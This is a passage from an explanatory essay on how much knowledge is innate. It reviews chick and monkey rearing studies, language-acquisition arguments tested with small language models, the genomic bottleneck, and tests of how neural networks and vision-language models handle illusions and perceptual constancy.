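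If the preferences of males and females had cancelled out, individual chicks should still have preferred one sequence or the other. Santolin and colleagues answer that a preference appears in the first few minutes and fades, or that repeated testing leads chicks to imprint on the second sequence as well. The first test trial of the 2019 experiment cannot settle this, because its average of 52.6% had a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 76%, which includes both the 37% scored by Santolin's original chicks and the 64% scored by the later females. But a theory that allows a preference for either sequence, depending on sex and strain, is hard to refute. A joint experiment on birds of known sex, with the expected direction of preference stated beforehand, would be more informative than either study.

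Even if chicks cannot learn sequences, they may learn in other ways. Wood and colleagues propose that chicks link images that follow each other slowly and smoothly, which would let them connect different views of one object. Learning which shape follows another involves longer time gaps and may need a more mature memory. Human infants do not learn such sequences until they are about five months old.

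### Monkeys raised without faces

Controlled rearing can also show that an ability depends on experience. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported on monkeys raised by masked caregivers so that they never saw a face. Monkeys normally develop patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. The face-deprived monkeys developed patches for other categories, such as hands, but not for faces. They also lacked the usual preference for looking at faces over other things.

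In 2008 Yoichi Sugita had reported nearly the opposite. In his experiment, monkeys raised without seeing faces for 6 to 24 months preferred pictures of faces to other pictures and could tell individual faces apart, both human and monkey. After a month of seeing only one species' faces, they became much worse at distinguishing faces of the other species. The two studies differed in the monkeys' ages and in how the researchers tested them, and both used few animals. Arcaro and colleagues also acknowledged that experience might be necessary to maintain face patches rather than to form them.

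Newly hatched chicks that have never seen a face approach patterns of three dark spots arranged like two eyes and a beak, and researchers have found neurons in such chicks that respond selectively to this arrangement. A crude inborn preference like this could direct a young animal's attention to faces, and the animal could learn the rest from experience. The deprived monkeys would then lack face patches because they had no faces to look at, though this does not explain why Arcaro's monkeys showed no preference for faces.

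### From chicks to people

Wood and Wood argue that studying chicks can help explain human development because birds and mammals process sensory signals with similar circuits. Like the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, the visual part of a chick's brain contains cells tuned to the orientation and direction of moving edges. However, the layout differs, birds and mammals diverged about 300 million years ago, and similar circuits could encode different assumptions.

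Chicks and babies also face different problems. A chick must follow its mother within a day or so of hatching, and would soon be lost if it forgot her whenever she walked behind a bush. A baby is carried for months and has time to learn. In their study of hidden objects, Wood and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to animals that mature more slowly and learn more flexibly. The chicks show that a brain can expect hidden objects to persist without having seen anything hidden, which weakens any claim that babies must learn this from watching things disappear and return. Human brains may still develop the expectation in a different way.

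## Arguments about how much must be built in

Chicks expect hidden objects to persist even if they have never seen an object hidden, but that result concerns one assumption in one species. Three broader arguments address how much must be built into learners in general. They are based on how little language children hear, how little information a genome can hold, and the history of AI.

### The speech that children hear

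English speakers turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?" by moving "is" to the front. A child who heard only short sentences like this could conclude either that speakers move the first "is" or that they move the main "is", which goes with the subject of the whole sentence. The two rules give different results for "The man who is tall is in the room". Moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is in the room?", while moving the main one produces the grammatical "Is the man who is tall in the room?"

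Noam Chomsky argued that the rule about the first "is" is simpler, since a learner can follow it by counting along the words, and that a child may go for years without hearing a sentence that rules it out. Yet English speakers all end up with the other rule. He inferred that children start out expecting grammar to depend on the structure of sentences. This is the best-known case of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Dupre, in *Innateness and Language*, gives its general form, which for English questions comes to this:

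1. Children come to know that the main "is" moves.
2. The speech they hear does not single out this rule.
3. General learning abilities could not find the rule from that speech.
4. Therefore something innate guides children to it.
5. Whatever guides them is specific to language.
6. Therefore children have an innate capacity specific to language.

Few people dispute that something innate helps. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, a leading critic of Chomsky, thinks children have innate abilities for finding patterns, sharing attention and working out what other people are thinking, but he denies that any of these evolved for language alone.

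Children come to know the rule only over time. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children under about four and a half formed such questions correctly 38% of the time, and older children, up to nearly six, did so 80% of the time. The improvement could be due to learning or maturation.

Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimate that less than 0.1% of the sentences adults address to children provide the key evidence. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (the first author is a different Yang), found 0.22% in a broader collection of speech and simple writing. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year. At 5 million words and five words a sentence, a child would hear a million sentences a year, and 0.1% of those is 1,000. The evidence is therefore scarce but probably not absent. Dupre replies in defence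 of nativism that a child must also notice these sentences and analyse them correctly, and that one child who managed without them would be enough to support the argument.

It is harder to explain how children come to know which sentences are impossible. No English speaker turns "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into the question "What will Selim sell his car and?" Children mostly hear acceptable sentences, so they seem to have no evidence that this one is impossible.

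A Bayesian learner can treat the absence of a type of question as evidence that the grammar forbids it. Suppose the learner considers a strict grammar that forbids the type and a loose one under which it would make up 1% of all questions. Each ordinary question is then 1/0.99 times as probable under the strict grammar as under the loose one. After 1,000 ordinary questions and no forbidden ones, the evidence favours the strict grammar by about 23,000 to 1. This works only if the learner already has both grammars in mind and assumes that people use whatever their grammar allows. A nativist can fairly ask where the learner got the two grammars.

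### What language models prove

Large language models are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Today's models write fluent, grammatical English, although their designers do not program any grammar into them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* treats them as possibility proofs. Their fluency makes it very hard to defend a strong version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which holds that no general learner could get the rules of a language from examples, however many it had.

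Some linguists object that the models have learned only statistics about strings of words, which Chomsky showed in 1957 to be inadequate for grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that Chomsky was criticizing a much simpler kind of model. People learn language from sound, and nobody concludes from this that they can represent only sounds. Researchers have also found internal states in language models that correspond to the nested structure of sentences, and altering those states changes the models' output accordingly.

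Two doubts remain even about the possibility proof. First, a model might produce the right sentences using rules unlike those in human heads, and Chomsky's argument concerns what people know rather than what they say. Second, the transformer, the network design behind most current models, may be biased towards the kind of structure that grammar has, because its attention mechanism links words that stand far apart. Julie Kallini and colleagues found that language models learn ordinary languages more easily than artificial ones that no human community speaks, such as English with its word order reversed. This makes the models look more like people but also suggests that they have a bias. To use them against nativism, an empiricist has to show that the bias is general, for instance towards patterns that are easy to compress.

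The developmental version of the argument is only that children cannot learn grammar from what they hear. Large language models are poor evidence against it because they are trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A child hearing 5 million words a year would need about two million years to hear ten trillion. Researchers have therefore started training models on about as many words as a child hears.

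### Models trained on a child's share of words

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited teams to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the upper limit is 100 million because children can acquire a language from fewer words than that.

Yang and colleagues tested the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument more directly. They trained small transformers on 10, 30 or 50 million words, about what children have heard between the ages of three and five. Three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. They removed every sentence that gave direct evidence for the rules being tested, so the models had only indirect evidence. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model scored a point when it gave the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

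| Rule | Sentence that breaks it | Model, 10 million words | Model, 50 million words | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Did the man who read the table will leave? | 56% | 54% | 38% | 80% |
| Islands (phrases that question words cannot leave) | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68% | 72% | 55–67% | 78–93% |
| Binding (what "himself" can refer to) | The boy said the girl likes himself. | 53% | 65% | 58% | 89% |
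| "Wanna" | Who do you wanna laugh? | 78% | 85% | no figure | no figure |

The children's figures come from older experiments in which children produced sentences or acted them out, so the figures are not on the same scale as the models'. The difference in trend is still informative, since children improve greatly within a year or two while the models improve slowly or not at all.

Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to these rules, because the models beat chance on all four. That seems right for islands and "wanna". But on yes/no questions, the case that made the argument famous, the score of 54% is barely better than guessing, and a model trained on 100 million words, including the direct evidence, scored 52%. The same kind of network trained on 40 gigabytes of text reached 79%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every part of the test. So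 the question rule can be learned from text, but nobody has yet shown that a general learner can learn it from the amount of language a child gets.

Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. With 50 million words, the models scored 54% on questions whether or not it was included. This weakens the second premise as nativists usually state it, since the lack of those sentences was not what limited the models' scores.

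The training task may matter more than the sentences. In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned to move the first auxiliary verb. Futrell and Mahowald describe later work in which Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on the same sentences to predict text, and these networks learned the rule based on structure instead. The networks' advantage was a procedure rather than content or architecture, and the procedure contained nothing about grammar. Most successes of this kind come from small artificial sets of sentences, so they may not carry over to real speech.

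Yang and colleagues also tested three built-in biases in networks trained on 10 million words. They trained one network on nested brackets before it saw any English, pushed another to attend to words according to their place in a parsed sentence, and gave a third an initial preference for recent words, which faded during training, to imitate a young child's short memory. The parsing bias and the fading preference raised scores on general tests of grammar. Gains on the four disputed rules were smaller and less consistent. The parsing bias helped with questions and binding, and bracket training combined with the fading preference helped with islands. This is some evidence against nativists who expect one innate principle to explain all the cases, although building the bias in differently might have worked better.

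Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the BabyLM work and related studies in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. On a standard grammar test, the best model scored 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people agree with the expected answers nearly 90% of the time. These scores make the models seem more comparable to children than they are, because only about a tenth of the winning model's training text was speech to children. Much of the rest was educational web pages and machine-written textbooks. Teams may also train a model on the same text up to ten times. Ten passes through 100 million words add up to a billion words, and a child hearing 7 million words a year would need over 140 years to hear that many.

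Bazin and colleagues reviewed a study in which models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children did no better on a grammar test than models trained on Wikipedia. They take such results as a sign that the models learn differently from children. They conclude that BabyLMs have neither refuted nor confirmed the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. This is a fair reading of the scores, because a model might fail for lack of innate grammar or for lack of the sights, gestures and conversation that come with speech at home.

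In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children, equal to about three months of a child's waking life. The network learned to judge depth, track motion and pick out objects, often about as well as systems trained with human labels. Aw and colleagues distinguish innate learning machinery from innate content, and their network had only the machinery. The result makes it harder to argue that children's visual experience is too poor for them to learn these abilities from it. The study did not test object permanence.

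### What a genome can hold

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador approaches the question from biology. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Many animals behave in complex ways too soon after birth to have learned how.
2. Inherited wiring must therefore produce much of that behaviour.
3. A mammal's genome is far too small to list the connections in its brain.
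4. Therefore the genome must carry compact rules for growing the wiring.

Spiders hunt from birth, and colts walk within hours. Deer mice of different species dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Zador adds that children could not learn to recognise things from labelled examples, as many image networks do. One such network needed over ten million examples, and a child who asked "What's that?" every second, twelve hours a day, would take about 230 days to collect as many answers. This is evidence against learning from labels, but not against learning from unlabelled experience, as Aw's network did. The first premise therefore depends on the evidence from newborn animals.

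The numbers behind the third premise are simple. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or some 100 trillion connections. Naming the target of one connection means picking one neuron out of 100 billion, which takes

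log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 36.5 bits

A full list of the connections in a human brain would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times as much as the human genome holds. Zador calls the gap "at least six orders of magnitude", slightly more than these figures give. Recording the strength of each connection would take still more bits. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, is large enough to specify all its connections. A table of every possible connection among the worm's 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million.

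A short rule can specify a large structure. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. The calculation therefore rules out an inherited list of connections, but very little inherited knowledge. A default direction for light, accurate to one degree, takes log₂(360) or about 8.5 bits, although the genome would also have to specify wiring that uses the default. Elman and colleagues thought innate representations unlikely because genes could hardly specify the detailed connections between cortical neurons. Zador in effect replies that genes might specify a rule that produces the right connections.

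Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that species with smaller genomes relative to their brain size should depend more on learning, which has to supply what the genes leave out. The numbers are compatible with both readings because they limit how much detail can be inherited but don't determine how much of the remaining structure comes from growth rules and how much from experience.

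Zador suspects that the genome's limited capacity is useful. The marbled lungfish has a genome over 40 times larger than the human one, so evolution could apparently have made the human genome larger. A small genome may have room only for wiring rules that work in many situations, not for details specific to one ancestor's surroundings.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). Their "genome" is a small network that generates the connections of a larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the molecules that help growing nerve fibres find their targets. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

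The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, used its output as the large network's new starting point, and repeated the cycle. For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one 1,973, a 322-fold compression. A large network generated by the small one got 94% of digits right before any training, compared with 10% for an untrained network with random connections and about 98% after full training. With 1,038-fold compression, the untrained score was 79%. Scrambling the generated connections reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had captured more than the general spread of connection strengths.

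Starting with high accuracy did not make the networks learn faster. On colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they began at 76% instead of 10% and then improved along the same curve as a network starting from nothing. Learning the digits also slowed later learning of clothing pictures. Transfer worked better from the photographs to pictures of house numbers. Compressed connections in the first two layers, which pick up simple features, led to faster learning than uncompressed ones, but compressed connections in the last two layers hindered learning. This fits Zador's suspicion that a bottleneck keeps what is general, but only for the early stages of vision.

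Ordinary training often made a simulated cheetah move in odd ways, such as sliding along on its back. Networks generated from the compressed form made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. The compression in this task was only about fivefold.

These experiments show that a short code can hold a working skill, but they are far from showing how real genomes do it. The largest compression factor was in the thousands, for a video game, whereas the human brain would need 600,000. The method also feeds what each network has learned back into its genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues admit is biologically unrealistic, since animals do not genetically pass on what they learn.

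Later versions vary the method. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes one where the genome stores a range of likely strengths for each connection and development picks a strength at random from that range. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a network added modules as it learned a series of tasks. The newest modules had irregular connections when the network learned them directly, but simple, repetitive ones when a genome network generated them. The researchers interpret the simpler connections as a guard against overfitting, though the method partly guarantees them because the same small code must generate every module.

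### The bitter lesson

Zador concludes that AI should borrow more structure from brains. A few months earlier, the computer scientist Rich Sutton had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He describes a repeated pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, and this helps for a while. Then progress stalls, and a more general method that can use far more computing power overtakes them. Sutton expects the pattern to continue because computing keeps getting cheaper. He concludes that designers should build in only general methods for discovering structure, chiefly search and learning.

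Sutton's examples are chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He lists "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" among the things that designers should not build in. Space, objects and agents are also on Spelke's list of what babies have from the start.

Sutton's argument generalizes from a handful of cases that he chose himself. It also concerns what works best in the long run, as computing power grows, so a robot maker with a fixed budget and a deadline may still do better with some physics built in. The argument does not cover children, who cannot wait for more computing power.

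Gary Marcus (2018) had argued for built-in structure a year earlier in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, which asks whether AI systems should start with substantial innate machinery, as he thinks people do, or whether powerful learning makes that unnecessary. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. Its makers described it as starting from a blank slate, though they had given it the rules of each game and a procedure for searching through possible moves. Sutton's account of vision also includes some built-in structure. He writes that modern networks use only convolution and certain invariances, but convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a thing looks the same wherever it appears.

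How far this counts against Sutton depends on the kind of structure. Search is general, and Sutton recommends it. Convolution is closer to what he warns against because it encodes a fact about images, but that fact is very broad and isn't specific to objects such as cats or chairs. Marcus would accept both as innate. He counts learning mechanisms as innate machinery, and he argues in his later essay that at least one must be innate because a learner cannot learn every way of learning. Sutton can accept this. They disagree about how much knowledge of particular subjects should be built in alongside the general methods, and the best evidence on this comes from experiments that train systems with and without such knowledge.

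Philosophers have had the same argument about labels. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) criticises Childers and colleagues, who hold that AI systems support rationalism because they need substantial built-in biases. The paper objects that rationalists and empiricists already agree that both people and AI systems need such biases. It adds that the engineering dispute bears on human minds only if AI systems learn as people do.

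It also lists the philosopher Robert Long among those who credit empiricist designs for AI's recent success. Long asks separately whether human-level AI needs built-in structure for particular subjects and whether building it in is the most practical route. Arguments that such structure is necessary often follow the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, but Long objects that AI systems need not share a child's shortage of data, since a developer can use a trillion words if a child's 30 million are too few. On the practical question, he sees a trade-off between coding structure by hand and letting a system find it, and thinks the past decade favours the latter.

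This argument seems right about what is possible. It would be less persuasive for a skill where nobody can collect much data, and it gives no reason to think that children could do without their built-in assumptions.

### Evolution as a search for structure

Long also uses evolution to argue against the claim that built-in structure is necessary. Evolution began with no knowledge of objects, faces or grammar and still produced human minds, so a general process can produce such minds. Zador describes the same history as two nested loops, in which evolution, the outer loop, adjusts genomes over generations and learning, the inner loop, adjusts one brain over one lifetime. On this view, training an artificial network has to do what both loops do, and Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as supervised learning.

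The comparison between language models and children would be less lopsided if children inherit knowledge through evolution. A child's few million words a year would then add to that inheritance, while a model would have to get the equivalent of both from its trillions of words.

However, a child inherits at most 6 billion bits, for the whole body, while a model with a trillion connection strengths at 16 bits each stores 16 trillion bits, over 2,600 times as much. There was also little time for knowledge of language to evolve, since modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old. So training a network cannot simply be the equivalent of evolution, and most of what the network stores about English must correspond to what a child learns.

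Marcus objects to calling evolution a form of learning. Someone once told him that the structure of the hand was learned, and he regards this as winning the argument by redefinition. If everything that natural selection produces counts as learned, nothing can be innate. Zador's description of evolution and learning as loops avoids this problem because he reserves "learning" in animals for changes within a lifetime. Treating evolution as a search then explains where innate structure comes from without changing what "innate" means. It also reduces the conflict with Sutton, who objects to structure that people design but not to structure that a search discovers.

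Engineers can also use one training process to set the starting point for another. McCoy and Thomas Griffiths trained a network on many small artificial languages, adjusting its starting connections until it could learn a new language from a few examples. It then learned about as well as a Bayesian program with an explicit prior, and they concluded that they had distilled the prior into the network. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) reply that the training only gave the network a favourable starting point. Its objective stayed the same, and does not penalise an implausible rule that happens to fit the examples. They report that the network overfits and does badly on new data, unlike a real Bayesian learner.

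## Illusions and constancies in artificial networks

Experimenters can control what an artificial network sees even more strictly than what a chick sees. They can train a network with no built-in assumptions about lamps or objects and then show it an illusion. If the network makes the same error as people, its training was enough to produce that error. The illusion therefore does not require an inborn assumption, though people could still have inherited one.

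The argument works only if training caused the error. Architecture alone can produce an illusion, so researchers need to compare the network with untrained networks or with ones trained on other pictures. The error should also match the human error in direction and roughly in size, and it should vanish when researchers alter the figure so that it no longer fools people.

### Early cases

Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained fifty small networks to estimate a surface's reflectance, the proportion of light it reflects. The training scenes were computer drawings of overlapping grey discs, like fallen leaves, under patchy light. Each network received only the luminance (reflectance multiplied by illumination) at 400 points and output the reflectance of the central patch. The networks were trained by comparing their outputs with the true values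 and adjusting their connections.

On 10,000 new scenes, the networks' typical error was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Corney and Lotto then showed them illusions that were not in their training. The networks overestimated the reflectance of a grey patch by 0.36 on the darkest backgrounds and underestimated it by 0.17 on the lightest. The dark background also causes most of this illusion in people. The networks also reproduced White's illusion, in which stripes change the apparent lightness of identical grey patches.

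Two controls suggest that these errors came from training. The illusions grew stronger as the networks got better at their task. Networks trained on flat scenes, without nearer surfaces under separate lighting, still showed the contrast illusion but not White's illusion. Corney and Lotto concluded that an illusion occurs when the actual scene differs from the one past experience makes most probable.

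Their numbers do not quite fit this conclusion. Neither illumination nor reflectance could exceed 1 in their artificial world, so a patch with a luminance of 0.5 had to reflect at least 0.5. Yet when light rings surrounded such a patch, the networks estimated its reflectance at 0.32, which was impossible at that luminance. The regular rings were unlike the training scenes, so the networks probably extrapolated badly.

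A network can also show an illusion without any experience of scenes. In 2013 Astrid Zeman and colleagues tested the Müller-Lyer figure on HMAX, a network modelled on the brain's object-recognition pathway. They trained it to sort lines into long and short, and it misjudged the figure in the same direction as people do. The training used no natural images, so the network could not have learned the illusion from rooms or landscapes. Its early layers apply fixed filters resembling cells in the visual cortex, which makes architecture a likely cause. This fits the finding that people blind from birth experience the illusion by touch.

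In 2018 Eiji Watanabe and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of videos filmed by a moving viewer. They showed it "rotating snakes", a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. The network predicted rotation in the direction people see, and no motion in similar pictures that people see as still. But Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) trained ten networks of the same design on the same videos, and these differed widely in whether they showed the illusion. None predicted motion for a grey version that people see moving. A network's match with human vision can therefore depend on its random starting connections.

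### Learning about gloss without a teacher

Corney and Lotto's networks learned from the true reflectance of each patch, which children are never told. In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) trained networks on 10,000 unlabelled, computer-made pictures of bumpy surfaces, some glossy and some matte, under six kinds of lighting. The networks learned to compress each picture into ten numbers and to predict pixels from their neighbours. In doing so, they came to encode glossy and matte surfaces differently.

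The researchers then found the boundary that best separated the glossy codes from the matte ones, and used a picture's distance from this boundary as the network's gloss rating. Twenty people rated 50 new surfaces. Ratings from the networks trained without labels accounted for 84% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 40% for networks trained with gloss labels. Both kinds of network told glossy from matte about 99% of the time, so their accuracy did not show which was more like people. The networks trained without labels also made errors that people make when a surface's shape or lighting changes its apparent gloss.

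A much simpler system can also predict human gloss ratings. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues collected ratings of thousands of computer-generated objects, then trained some networks to copy the ratings and others to estimate the true reflectance. A network with a single filter, trained on the ratings, predicted people's judgements better than the best network trained on reflectance. The brain could inherit or learn such a simple filter, so a good match to human errors does not show that learning causes them.

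### A network with better constancy than people

Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, gave people and a network the same task. A computer-drawn scene contained two small patches, one shaded by a large sphere and the other under a lamp. Observers adjusted the reflectance of the lit patch until it seemed to match the shaded one. The researchers scored each match as

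constancy = log(r / r₀) / log(r₁ / r₀)

where r is the reflectance the observer chose, r₁ is the true reflectance of the shaded patch, and r₀ is the setting at which both patches would send equal light to the eye. A score of 1 means perfect constancy and 0 means none. If the shaded patch reflects 0.4 and the other receives four times as much light, r₀ is 0.1, and an observer who chooses 0.2 scores 0.5.

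The network scored 0.79 on average. The paper gives the human average as 0.32 in one place and 0.38 in another. In the example, the network would choose about 0.30 and people about 0.16 or 0.17.

Flachot and colleagues then removed one clue at a time. When they made the contrast between a patch and its immediate surroundings uninformative about reflectance, people's score fell to 0.09 but the network's barely changed. When they removed the shadows from the floor, the network did much worse, while people did about the same. The network had learned to use shadows, whereas people relied mostly on local contrast.

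In a follow-up, the researchers found that a network could also learn from a flaw in common rendering software, which leaves more speckle in dim areas. The speckle did not help people. A network can therefore achieve constancy in ways that would not work outside its training pictures.

The network did better than people on the same images, so ambiguity in the image does not by itself make people's errors unavoidable. This weakens Corney and Lotto's claim that every animal that sees must share human illusions. The differences do not show that people are born with constancy, because a learner with other scenes, feedback or architecture might make the same errors as people. The comparison also favours the network, which trained on over 100,000 scenes much like the test scenes. People learned in a more varied world, where relying on local contrast may work better.

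The training goal also matters. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) reports human-like colour constancy in a network that predicts surface colours without first estimating the light.

### Seeing an illusion or recalling it

Vision-language models take a picture and a question as input and answer in words. Their training data include famous illusions with explanations, so a model could give the textbook answer without comparing anything in the picture. Researchers can test for this by altering the figure so that the textbook answer is wrong.

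Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested vision-language models on 27 illusions and altered versions of them. In the original Ebbinghaus figure, for example, the two central circles are the same size, while in the altered version their sizes differ. The researchers also drew both versions without the misleading surroundings. A model scored a point only if it correctly answered two questions, one asking whether the targets were the same and the other whether they were different.

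| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Classic, no misleading parts | Altered, no misleading parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-5 usually answered correctly on the classic figures, but it kept giving the same answers after the figures were altered so that those answers were wrong. It missed real differences, whereas people who experience the illusions see differences that do not exist. Some of the drop in its score on the altered figures reflects ordinary difficulty with small differences, because its score also fell on the figures without misleading parts. But most models failed on altered illusions even where people reliably noticed the change.

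When told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, GPT-5 scored 64 percentage points higher on altered size illusions but 84 points lower on the classic ones. The instruction seems to have replaced one default answer with another.

Sun and colleagues tested models from 2025. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each illusion had a reversed version, in which the misleading parts favoured the other answer, and a control with no misleading parts.

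When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, or a similar question about physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When asked how the picture looked, Sonnet gave illusory answers again, and did so 71% to 89% of the time even after the prompt had stated the truth. When Sonnet was allowed to think, 85% of its answers that named a side named the one people would choose. Always naming the same side would have given 50%, because the reversed pictures swap the sides.

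Some answers clearly came from recognising the figure. The Fraser spiral is a set of circles that looks like a spiral because of a twisted pattern. The models called it a spiral at least 94% of the time even when Watanabe had left out the twist. They also reported a Kanizsa triangle, which people see between three notched discs, even when the notches faced outwards and suggested no triangle.

The reversed pictures do not rule out recall for the other illusions. A model could recognise a Müller-Lyer figure, find the line with spreading fins and apply the rule that this line looks longer, whichever side it is on. Watanabe accepts that the models may have learned how people describe such figures. The correct answers about physical fact could also come from memory, because the lines or patches in the illusion pictures were always equal and real differences appeared only in the controls.

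Recall does not explain everything, however, because the Ponzo illusion is also famous and Sonnet's answers did not follow its converging lines. A better test would put real differences of several sizes into the illusion pictures and measure how large a difference cancels the illusion, as Segall and colleagues did with people.

### Constancy in vision-language models

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models with questions about whether an object's colour, size or shape had really changed. Average scores were 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size, and larger models did better on all three. The models ranged from small open ones that scored below 20% to GPT-4o, which scored above 90%, so the averages are a poor guide to how well the best current models perform.

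Networks perceive shape more accurately when they learn from several views of an object. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report that networks trained on sequences of views, with signals about the viewer's movement, match human accuracy in tests of three-dimensional shape. This fits Gibson's view that a moving viewer has much richer information than a still one.

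*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) compared 12 open models with 420 people on judging the appearance of materials. In the simplest task, participants saw a reference object and chose which of two others had the same material. People were right 80% of the time and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, 77%. The model did slightly better than people when the lighting changed (80% against 77%) but worse when the shape changed (74% against 83%). People and the model tended to make more mistakes on the same pictures, and the same lighting led both to judge surfaces as glossier.

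However, people and the model used gloss differently when judging materials. When people judged that two objects differed in both gloss and metallic appearance, they still called them the same material 14% of the time, while the model did so 39.5% of the time. A model can therefore have similar scores and similar illusions of gloss to people but decide what an object is made of in a different way.

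Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, tested whether models can estimate the colour of light, which matters for colour constancy. They drew a standard colour chart under light ranging from yellowish (2,700 kelvin) to bluish (10,000 kelvin) and asked for the light's colour temperature. One open model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, answered 5,500 kelvin, a typical daylight value, for all 27 pictures. It behaved like a Bayesian observer whose prior for daylight is so strong that the image makes no difference.

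GPT-5.4 had the smallest average error, 715 kelvin, but much of its advantage came from the chart, which photographers use widely and which probably appears often in training data. When the researchers replaced the chart with random colours, GPT-5.4's error nearly doubled to 1,417 kelvin. Claude Opus 4.7's error fell from 978 to 752 kelvin, so not every model depended on the familiar chart.

### Questions that are easy for people

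Current models have closed much of the gap on simple questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four similar versions, and those five models averaged 86% when they had to answer all four correctly four times each. If errors occurred at random 3% of the time, a model would get all 16 answers right only about 61% of the time, so the models' errors must cluster on particular questions.

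Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common were misjudged positions and miscounted objects. A separate AI model classified the errors, and a second classifier put the share at 72%. Vision errors were likely to be common, since 58% of the questions included a picture and the researchers had kept only questions that some earlier model got wrong. But extra reasoning also helped much less with vision than with mathematics. It raised the share of question groups that Gemini 4 Carbon answered reliably from 55% to 98% in mathematics and from 67% to 70% in vision.

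In 8% of wrong answers, the models answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, much as GPT-5 did with the altered illusions. People did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, the reverse of the models. The choice of questions also affects how close the models seem to people. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, all of which people can solve, and the best of the eight models it tested reached only 65.6% with three attempts per question.

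## Networks that learn about objects from video

Babies look longer when an object seems to vanish. Supporters of core knowledge take this as a sign of innate knowledge, but a learner might come to expect objects to persist by predicting what it will see next. To test this, researchers train networks on video, without giving them explicit information about objects, and then run versions of the infant tests on them. How strongly a network's success counts against innate knowledge depends on what its designers supplied besides the video.

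### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

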